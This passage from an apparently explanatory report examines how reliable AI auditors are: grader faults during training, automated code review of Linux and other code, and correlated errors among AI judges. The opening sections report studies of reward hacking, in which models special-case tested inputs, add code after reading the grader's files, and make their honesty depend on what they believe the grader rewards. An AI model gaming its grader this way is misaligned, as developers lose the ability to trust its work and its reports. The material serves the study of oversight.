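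Some of these errors have already gone into training. Rajan examined a public collection of AI-written fixes. Its developers had kept only the fixes that passed the tests and used them to train a coding model. Of 873 fixes, an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and two other reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. One of the wrong fixes gave special treatment to the exact case that the test checked. No person labeled these fixes, and Rajan did not measure what the model learned from them. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate study in which six models learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the models began to cheat within their first hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

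### Learning what the grader wants

The calculation with one attempt in a thousand assumed that a model finds the grader's errors by accident, but a model that thinks about its grader could look for them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures how far a model aims to satisfy its grader. This is hard to see from ordinary behavior, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader acts just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

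The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

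| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader against users or developers more often, on average, as training went on, though the rise was clearer on some tests than on others. Developers would normally add safety training before releasing a model, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used. They suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek the grader's approval even if nobody intends this.

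A model like this makes grader errors more serious, because it could work out what the grader probably checks and aim for that, rather than finding a fault by chance after many attempts. Højmark and colleagues show one hand-picked example in which a model added irrelevant code to its answer because it had found a file showing that the grader checked for that code. Fixing the grader would stop that trick, but the model might still look for another.

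### Who finds the fault first?

A model that can find a fault in a grader can report it to the developers before training or exploit it during training. The developers have some advantages, since they can show an auditor the grader's code and the official solution, which the model in training normally doesn't see. They also need to repair each fault only once, even if they train many models with the grader afterwards.

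The model in training makes far more attempts than an auditor can. Suppose a fault comes up in one attempt in 100,000. An audit of a thousand random attempts has a 1% chance of finding it, while a training run with a million attempts will almost certainly hit it. An auditor therefore has to search much more cleverly than by trial and error, and Rajan's results show that using the strongest model available also helps. An audit by a model weaker than the one in training gives poor protection, especially as the trained model improves.

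Finding the fault is also easier than repairing it. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong fixes it had found, but 61.9% of these tests also rejected the official fix. An AI judge declared seven of eight faulty tasks repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. When Rajan kept only tests that the official fix passed and the wrong fix failed, 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the public training collection got a working test. For code, an external check can therefore confirm both the fault and the repair. But that check requires a correct solution to run, and nobody has one for a rubric that scores medical advice or a chatbot's honesty.

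Repairs also leave some ways to cheat. According to Rajan, the hardening study cut a strong model's success rate at cheating on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. That is a large improvement for a benchmark, but a model in training gets many more tries at the cheats that still work.

Developers can therefore keep looking once training has begun. During the training of *Avalon-M1* (2026), its developers audited the records every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. They searched for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and reconstructed what the model had done in the three best sessions in each environment. The best sessions are a sensible place to look because a successful exploit usually scores very well.

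A trusted second grader can also help. Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader for one training step in ten, which was enough to get models that had stopped improving to improve again. Models that were learning to give wrong answers needed the accurate grader at every other step. Even then, most models kept using the magic word while also solving the problems. This remedy is expensive, and it works only if an accurate grader exists.

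AI bug-finding is therefore most likely to make training safer for tasks like programming, where developers can run a correct solution, audit the grader with a model at least as strong as the one they are training, and include enough tasks the model can solve honestly. For tasks where another model's opinion is the only check, developers also have to trust that this model reports what it finds and doesn't miss the same errors as the grader. These are also the tasks where developers most need graders better than people and where exploits are hardest to tell from good work.

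## How much does automated code review catch, and what does it miss?

Code review offers some of the best evidence on how much an AI auditor misses. In most software projects, programmers propose small changes, and someone reviews each one before it is added to the code. Bugs that reviewers miss often turn up later, so developers can test whether an AI reviewer would have caught them. Safety cases and grading rubrics have no comparable history of known mistakes.

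### Detection rate and precision

Suppose a proposed change contains ten bugs and an AI reviewer leaves eight comments, six about real bugs and two false alarms. The reviewer's detection rate is 60%, because it found six of the ten bugs. Its precision, the share of its comments that are right, is 75%.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models as code reviewers, calls the detection rate "recall" and combines it with precision in a score called F1:

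F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.67. A reviewer with 60% precision and 75% recall would get the same score, but its clean reports would be more reassuring because it would miss fewer bugs.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, since people can check each comment. Measuring the detection rate requires a list of the bugs that the reviewer should have found, and in practice that list contains only bugs somebody knows about. Suppose a reviewer finds 90 of a program's 100 known bugs. If the program also has 200 unknown bugs and the reviewer finds only ten of them, its real detection rate is 100 out of 300, or one third. A test based on the known bugs would still give 90%, as it would if there were no unknown bugs.

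### Sashiko's test on Linux

Sashiko, an AI system that appeared in March 2026, reviews the changes that developers send to the mailing lists for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the foundation owns the project and Google pays for the computing.

A review has eleven stages. In the first seven, a language model checks different aspects of the change, such as whether the code matches the change's description, whether it handles memory correctly and whether an attacker could exploit it. Later stages merge duplicate concerns, discard those that a closer look at the code doesn't support, and write up the rest as an email.

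A developer who fixes a bug in Linux normally tags the fix with the earlier change that caused the bug. Sashiko's developers took the last 1,000 fixes with such a tag, without filtering them. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* reports that the system, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs that these fixes addressed. Human reviewers had let all of these bugs through, so the project's documentation describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above the human level.

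The test can't support a comparison between automated and human review. It includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, so their score is zero by construction. A bug they catch never enters the kernel, so it never needs the tagged fix that would put it in the test.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) has the opposite bias. It scored models against the issues that human reviewers had flagged in 350 proposed changes from open-source projects. Eight leading models, shown only the changed lines, found between 15% and 31% of those issues. Kumar concluded that AI review remains far below the level of human experts, but the human score on this test is automatically 100% because only issues flagged by humans count.

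One test covers bugs that people catch and the other covers bugs they miss, so the two are more informative together. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 31% of the bugs that people catch and 53.6% of those they miss. It would find more bugs than people do only if people catch less than about 44% of all bugs, and neither test measures that share. The combination is also rough because the tests used different projects and models, and because reviewers flag many things that are not bugs.

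Sashiko's result is more useful as an estimate of what an AI reviewer adds after human review. Any bugs left in a change that people have passed are ones they missed, so finding about half of them would be a large improvement. But the test includes only bugs that somebody has since found. A similar test on OpenBSD would have left out the TCP flaw for the 27 years it went undiscovered.

### What kernel maintainers say

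Sashiko's documentation puts false alarms "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and places most of them in a gray zone. When the project launched, Roman Gushchin, one of its developers at Google, wrote that the project desperately needed better benchmarks, especially for false alarms. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Gushchin suggested a vetted set of perfect changes, on which any reported bug would be a false alarm. But someone would have to establish that those changes contain no bugs, which no reviewer can guarantee.

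The maintainers, who decide which changes enter their part of the kernel, soon disagreed about how noisy Sashiko was. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to its comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers under Morton objected, according to *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Stoakes replied that the figure counted reviews rather than individual comments.

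The share of reviews with at least one correct comment can be much higher than the share of comments that are correct. Suppose a review contains five comments, each with an independent 17% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.83^5, or about 61%. Morton could therefore see a useful comment in most reviews even if about five out of six comments were wrong.

In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) estimated in May that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's comments were false positives. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that roughly 80–90% of the comments he had seen were true positives. Neither gave a count. They maintain different parts of the kernel, where Sashiko may perform differently, and they may also judge borderline comments differently. In *Everyone insane or what?*, Paolo Bonzini (2026) pointed out that human maintainers also raise false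 alarms, but developers call them questions. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of Bonzini's submissions, including a few small bugs. Bonzini considered its reports worth reading for developers who submit complex changes, but not yet for maintainers.

Use has grown since then. The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, first had the reviews sent only to the author and the maintainer. Tso (2026) writes in *Re: Stop false review statements* that they found the false-alarm rate low enough to request reviews on their public list. In July, during a dispute over Sashiko, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said AI is "clearly a useful" tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). By August, developers were running several leading models on each proposed change to filter out invented problems (Posch, 2026, *Linux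 Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

This is decent evidence that many maintainers find Sashiko's comments worth their time. It is much weaker evidence about the detection rate, because maintainers don't see the bugs Sashiko misses.

### Bugs that a proof attempt exposed

Category Labs develops Monad, a blockchain (a shared record of payments that many computers maintain together). Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes several faults that AI models overlooked in ordinary review. The company's engineers found some of these faults while trying to prove the system correct, and would have found the others with a proof.

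One of them was in an early design for transaction fees. Monad uses account balances that are a few blocks old to decide whether to accept a transaction, and carries it out later. It reserves 10 coins in every account to make sure the sender can still pay the fee. The first version of the design checked after each transaction that the sender had not spent the reserve.

Suppose Alice has 10 coins and has authorized a program to act on her account. Bob sends a transaction that triggers this program, which moves all of Alice's coins elsewhere. Monad checks Bob's balance, finds no problem and continues. If it has already accepted Alice's next transaction, she can't pay the fee for it. In Monad as it stood in June 2026, that failure would have halted the blockchain.

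The rule about senders looks sensible, and nothing in the design document draws attention to the accounts the rule leaves out. The engineers found the gap in 2025 when they tried to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The proof had to cover everyone who might send the next transaction, including Alice, but the rule guaranteed nothing about her balance. In June 2026, Category Labs asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the same document. The model missed this fault but found another, perhaps subtler one.

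A different fault reached the code and crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find it when given the code and the design document. Category Labs then gave the model a formal specification of the faulty function. The model produced a bogus proof sketch when asked for one, but found the bug when asked for a counterexample in the same conversation. The company reports that models sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, then refute it immediately when asked.

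A third fault broke a rule of the C++ programming language. Suppose a program stores two lists of eight numbers side by side in memory. Writing to the ninth position of the first list changes the first number of the second, which may be what the programmer wanted. But C++ forbids writing past the end of a list, and the compiler may assume that it never happens. In the company's demonstration, a function set a number to 123, overwrote it with zero this way, and still returned 123. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a fault of this kind in Monad's code even though the engineers had asked it to look for violations of C++ rules.

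Category Labs has invested in formal verification since early 2025 and is hiring people to do more of it, so it has an interest in showing what ordinary review misses. It also chose these examples because models had missed them, and it considers its trials too small a sample for firm conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 found another design fault only after attempting a proof, but GPT-5.4 found it in an ordinary review, as did Claude Opus 4.8 three months later. The examples therefore don't give a detection rate. They do suggest that models search better when given an exact statement to refute than when asked to review the code, although someone has to write the right statement first.

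### When a nearby check looks sufficient

An AI reviewer can also notice a real bug and then talk itself out of it. To dismiss a suspected bug correctly, it has to rule out every input that might trigger it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example from an Android sound driver. In simplified form, the code does the following:

1. Reject the user's value if it is greater than 16.
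2. Copy the value into a variable called n.
3. Write to positions 1 to n − 1 of a list whose positions run from 0 to 15.

The program can write past position 15, the end of the list, even though the check in the first step seems to limit n to at most 16. The user's value has 64 bits, and n has only 32. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is less than 16, but its lower 32 bits, which the program copies into n, equal 17. The program then writes to position 16.

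Both an earlier AI filter and a manual review had overlooked this bug. As in OpenBSD, the reassuring argument ignored how computers store numbers.

Replacing the model's judgment with an analysis tool doesn't automatically help. To analyze the driver without the rest of Android, someone has to write a harness, a small program that supplies the code with inputs. An AI model writing the harness might repeat the false assumption from its explanation that the value lies between 0 and 16, which seems reasonable because normal use never goes outside that range. The tool would then correctly report that no error can occur in the harness, but the real driver would still have the bug.

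Li and colleagues built a system called Evident that prevents this particular mistake. The model writes the harness but has to let each relevant number take any value its type allows. Automated checks reject harnesses that narrow the inputs or skip part of the suspicious path, and a conventional analysis tool makes the final decision. They compared Evident with two approaches in which the model decides: BugLens, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All of them had to sort 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

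| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

Evident has the lowest accuracy because accuracy weights a dismissed bug and an unnecessary warning equally. The third column matters far more to someone who wants to trust a clean report. In that column, the methods that relied on the model's judgment missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

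The researchers also tested which of Evident's restrictions mattered. When the model could choose the range of inputs and nothing checked its harness, the system dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the range was too narrow. When the model saw the tool's results but made the final decision itself, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles whole numbers.

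Evident dismissed none of the 40 real bugs, but that sample is too small to show that it never would. A method that dismisses 7% of real bugs would still dismiss none of 40 about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model, so the checks may suit these warnings unusually well. Evident left 98 warnings for people to read, and only 40 of them were real.

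Sashiko's later stages also use a model to discard some of the concerns raised earlier, so some of the 46.4% of bugs it missed may have been flagged and then discarded.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

OpenAI trained a version of its Codex model to review code, including code written by Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to raise an issue only when this quantity is positive:

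P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and regaining concentration after a false alarm takes another five. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save a hundred hours, a 0.25% chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for everyday programming will therefore leave out many possible bugs that someone checking a dangerous system would want to know about. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction for graders used in training, which they want to catch as many mistakes as possible even if that means more false alarms.

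The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The gap could mean that the reviewer makes more mistakes on AI-written code, or that people care less about polishing code they didn't write. The figures don't show how many of the other 64% of changes had bugs.

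OpenAI also ran a controlled test of the detection rate, using issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed. The researchers varied how much computing GPT-5.1-Codex could use to look for them. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. It consistently found fewer of the known issues in Codex's code than in code written by people, and its performance on Codex's code also fell faster as it was given less computing. This should concern developers who expect AI to check the growing amount of code that AI writes. But the two sets of issues may not have been equally hard to find, and both left out anything that the earlier model had missed.

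A reviewer's performance also depends on how it gets its information. Kumar's models did worse when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. OpenAI found that its reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code. These results are compatible if looking things up helps models but extra material in the prompt distracts them. A detection rate measured with one setup may therefore not apply to another, even with the same model.

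### What is "no issues found" worth?

Suppose that one in ten changes contains a serious bug when it reaches an AI reviewer, and that the reviewer's detection rate is Sashiko's 53.6%. Of 1,000 changes, 100 have a bug, and the reviewer catches about 54. The other 946 get a clean report, and 46 of them have a bug. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious bug from 10% to 4.9%. (False alarms don't affect this result if they are equally common on good and bad changes.)

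In general, if the chance of a bug was p before the review and the detection rate is d, the chance after a clean report is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Detection rate | Chance of a bug after a clean report, if it was 10% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% | 46% |
| 31% | 7.1% | 41% |
| 53.6% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9% |

It is hard to know which row applies. Sashiko's rate is a reasonable choice for bugs that people miss at first but somebody eventually finds. If half of the remaining bugs are much better hidden and the reviewer finds only 5% of those, a clean report lowers the chance of a bug from 10% to 7.3%, and two-thirds of the bugs the reviewer misses are the better-hidden kind. Nobody has measured an AI reviewer's detection rate on safety cases, even for known faults, so there is no good reason to pick any particular row for them.

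In May, Kozlowski complained that Sashiko had given a proposed change a "Reviewed-by" tag, which under the kernel's rules expresses the opinion that no serious problems remain. He argued that only a person can hold such an opinion. Roeck, who trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews, replied that neither kind of review guarantees that a change is free of bugs. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, would not treat a tag from an AI as a sign that a change was ready to merge.

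The calculation supports Pinchart's caution, but it also shows that the review has some value. Under the first set of assumptions, 95% of changes with clean reports would have no serious bug, compared with 90% of changes that no AI had reviewed. A release of 100 changes with clean reports would contain about five serious bugs instead of ten, and the chance that it contained none would still be less than 1%.

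## Do AI auditors miss the same things as one another?

A developer who doubts an AI auditor's clean report can ask a second AI auditor to check the same item. The second report adds much less assurance if a common cause makes both auditors miss the same faults, as with separate arguments in a safety case.

### What a second auditor adds

Correlation measures how closely two auditors' misses go together. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. For two auditors who each miss a share p of the faults, with correlation r between their misses:

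P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

When p is 10%, the probability that both auditors miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.09r. Independent auditors would both miss 1% of the faults, but auditors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 5.5%. At that correlation, the second auditor finds 90% of all faults but only 45% of those the first one missed.

A related formula applies when several auditors each give a judgment, such as a score, and someone averages them. It gives the number of independent auditors whose average would be equally reliable:

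effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A group of k auditors with a correlation of r is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent auditors. Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Adding more auditors can never raise this effective number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation | Faults that two auditors both miss | Effective number of ten auditors |
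|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

The second formula assumes that the auditors' errors all vary by the same amount, and it uses the average correlation between pairs. It describes how much their average judgment would vary, so a developer can't use it to work out how many faults all ten would miss.

Two examples show how much this matters. In both, each auditor misses 10% of the faults, and the correlation between auditors' misses is 0.5. In the first, every auditor misses the same 5.3% of the faults, and each also misses 5% of the rest at random. Ten auditors together miss 5.3%, and a thousand would miss just as many. In the second, 18% of the faults are hard, and each auditor has an independent 45% chance of finding each one. Every auditor finds the rest. Ten auditors together miss only about 0.05% of the faults.

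### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers argued about this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, conjectured that teams working independently would rarely make matching errors. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

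*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the 241 outputs from each test with those of a trusted program.

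Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. The common faults always involved students from both universities, so classmates talking to each other can't explain them.

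Avizienis and several former students objected that the versions came from "classroom programmers" who had worked casually and tested too little. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which two teams had rarely made an identical mistake. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had counted identical faults instead of joint failures. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and in the 1986 experiment many did. The critics had not tested for independence. A later NASA-led group that included one of the critics examined 20 versions from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently.

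That largely settles the statistical question, at least for small programs written by students. Voting still helped a lot, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average majority of three failed on 0.004%, about seventeen times less often. The published counts imply that if the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, about forty times less often still.

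For systems that must almost never fail, engineers can't measure how much less reliable voting is than it would be if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

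Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs from different agents, in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but the worst trios still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their programs had the circle mistake. None of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing the best agent would have worked better than voting, but a developer without a trusted program for comparison would not know which agent that was.

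### Shared errors on questions with known answers

Most research on shared errors in language models uses questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

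More accurate models also made more similar errors. On the first set of questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same answer about 13 percentage points more often when both were wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The measure is like the kappa used for the safety experts who scored defeaters, but its chance level is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. The researchers also had nine models grade the answers of many others without an answer key. These judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy, since a judge is unlikely to catch a mistake it would have made itself. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be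 right but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

More recent models show even stronger correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

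Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose two judges each err on 5% of items, independently, and 4% of the answers in the key are wrong. Each judge will then appear to err on 8.6% of items, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.40, because both usually give the right answer where the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random had little effect, but they report this for the small models, whose own errors far outnumber those in the key. On a set of safety questions where the three leading models were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was 0.60, so either the models share many real mistakes or many of those labels are debatable.

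*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, while the language models in the comparison reason before answering. On the 84 errors that a decision model called Jev made most confidently, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

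The human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the models' instructions, so some of these "errors" could be reasonable readings of incomplete instructions. Essays by language learners were one clear exception, where the language models did not repeat the Decider's confident errors more often than chance. The Decider gave these essays the same grade as the human raters 47% of the time, compared with 30% for the best language model. The researchers could not explain these results.

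### Does a different provider help?

Many developers try to get independent opinions by using models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the majority vote.

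The studies disagree about whether models from the same company or family make more similar errors than models from different ones.

| Study and test | Measure | Extra similarity within a company or family |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 6.6 points |
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 2.2 points |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Error correlation | 0.05 |
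| Kohli, choosing the better answer | Error correlation | 0.11 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Error correlation | −0.02 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models, first dataset | Error correlation | −0.08 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models, second dataset | Error correlation | 0.19 |

Kim and colleagues have the best evidence for a company effect, because they had enough models to separate it from the effect of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' figure for leading models compares pairs from different companies with just three Gemini models. Even where changing company or family helps, a lot of correlation usually remains. In Kohli's test of sentence pairs, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. If the same correlations held for two auditors that each miss 10% of faults, switching families would lower the share of faults that both miss from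 4.9% to 4.5%, still far above the 1% for independent auditors.

Switching can also reduce favoritism when the judge would otherwise come from the same family as the system it judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four families it tested favored their own family's answers.

### Finding faults that nobody has listed

A panel of judges choosing between two answers usually needs a majority to be right, but a team of auditors looking for an unknown fault needs only one member to find it, provided an external check can confirm it. A second model might therefore help more with finding faults than with judging answers, and the few available studies suggest that it does.

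*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviews on 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model found 64 of them in total, while one review by that model and one by a GPT model found 85. Both models found 35 of those 85. If each had found the same number of errors but independently of the other, they would have found at least 96 in total. Adding a second model was therefore clearly better than using the same one twice, but the two models still tended to miss the same errors.

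*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI reviewers on code changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities. The best three together found about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities, and all eight found only one more than the best four. All eight missed the same 23, far more than would be expected if their misses were independent. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that the older GPT-5.6 Sol missed, while GPT-5.6 Sol found only four that GPT-6 Sol missed, so keeping the older model as a second reviewer would have added very little.

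The third study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), had models search software for vulnerabilities without a list of known ones to check against. Over two runs each, the models found 265 confirmed flaws, of which the best model found 160. Thirty-eight of the flaws turned up in only one model's runs. The total includes only flaws that at least one model found, so although these results look like good evidence of variety, they can't reveal a blind spot common to all the models. The code review test could reveal some of these blind spots because people already knew about its vulnerabilities.

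There are also signs of overlap outside such tests. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that different people now send duplicate reports of bugs every day, which had never happened before. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, who attributes the duplicates to people "finding the same things with the same tools". As with capture-recapture, the duplicates could mean either that few bugs remain or that everyone's tools find the same easy ones.

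### Making checkers differ

Small changes to how AI judges are prompted or run do little to make their errors more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9, because their errors became more alike.

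Adding weaker models lowers the correlation between judges, but this helps a majority vote only if the added judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading and small models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

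#### Different methods

A different method can help even if it is weak. In the earlier example with a blind spot, ten auditors miss 5.3% of the faults. Suppose a testing tool finds only 30% of faults, both inside and outside the blind spot. Adding it cuts the share missed to 3.7%, while adding a thousand more auditors of the same kind would change nothing.

In several cases from 2026, one method found a flaw that another had missed. A model that read FFmpeg's code found a flaw that years of fuzzing had missed. Category Labs' engineers found a design fault while attempting a proof, and a model's ordinary review still missed it afterwards. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares language models with Snyk's own tool, which searches code for known patterns of error. The models reliably found passwords written into the code and ways to run unauthorized commands, but they were weaker on missing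 resource limits and on repeated instances of the same flaw. In all 25 runs on one project, they also reported that a database query was open to attack when it was only mock code. The list of flaws to find came from Snyk's tool, so the tool's perfect score is not evidence of its accuracy, but the gaps in the models' results are still informative.

Different methods can still fail together if they start from the same mistake, such as a wrong specification. Differences between checkers also protect less against auditors that mislead on purpose, or against someone who looks for a flaw in each checker. The bogus Collatz proof, for example, exploited a flaw in each of two Lean kernels.

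#### Different information

Auditors who read the same documents can adopt the same false assumption. Some of the AI-written interceptor programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Similarly, every judge may have erred in the same direction because the rating conventions were omitted.

Knight and Leveson describe an older project that addressed this problem before anyone wrote the program. Two teams wrote separate formal specifications, which the researchers compared mathematically. Developers could similarly ask each AI auditor to state what a system must do before showing the auditor the official specification. They could also give one auditor the code without the author's explanation and another the records of how the system behaved. This might have helped with the Android sound driver, where a model's own explanation could misdirect its tests.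 None of the studies of correlated errors measures how much separating auditors in these ways helps.

#### People alongside models

Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. But the reference answer was whatever most of a hundred people had chosen, so a mistake most of them shared counted as correct, which makes people look more independent than they are. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

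Human and AI errors also overlap. The students of 1986 and the AI agents of 2026 both had trouble with geometry and with comparing angles at limited precision. Many of Jev's most confident errors were on items that people also found hard. Of the 72 such errors on panels with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. A human review and an AI filter both missed the bug in the Android driver. Models learn from what people write and often from people's ratings, so some overlap is to be expected.

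A person can still add something another model can't, such as knowing that a shop wants older accounts listed first. Human review works best if the person forms an opinion before reading the AI's report, just as DeepMind's outside reviewers formed theirs before reading each other's concerns. People who read a model's report first may accept its mistakes, and CriticGPT's invented bugs showed how that can happen.

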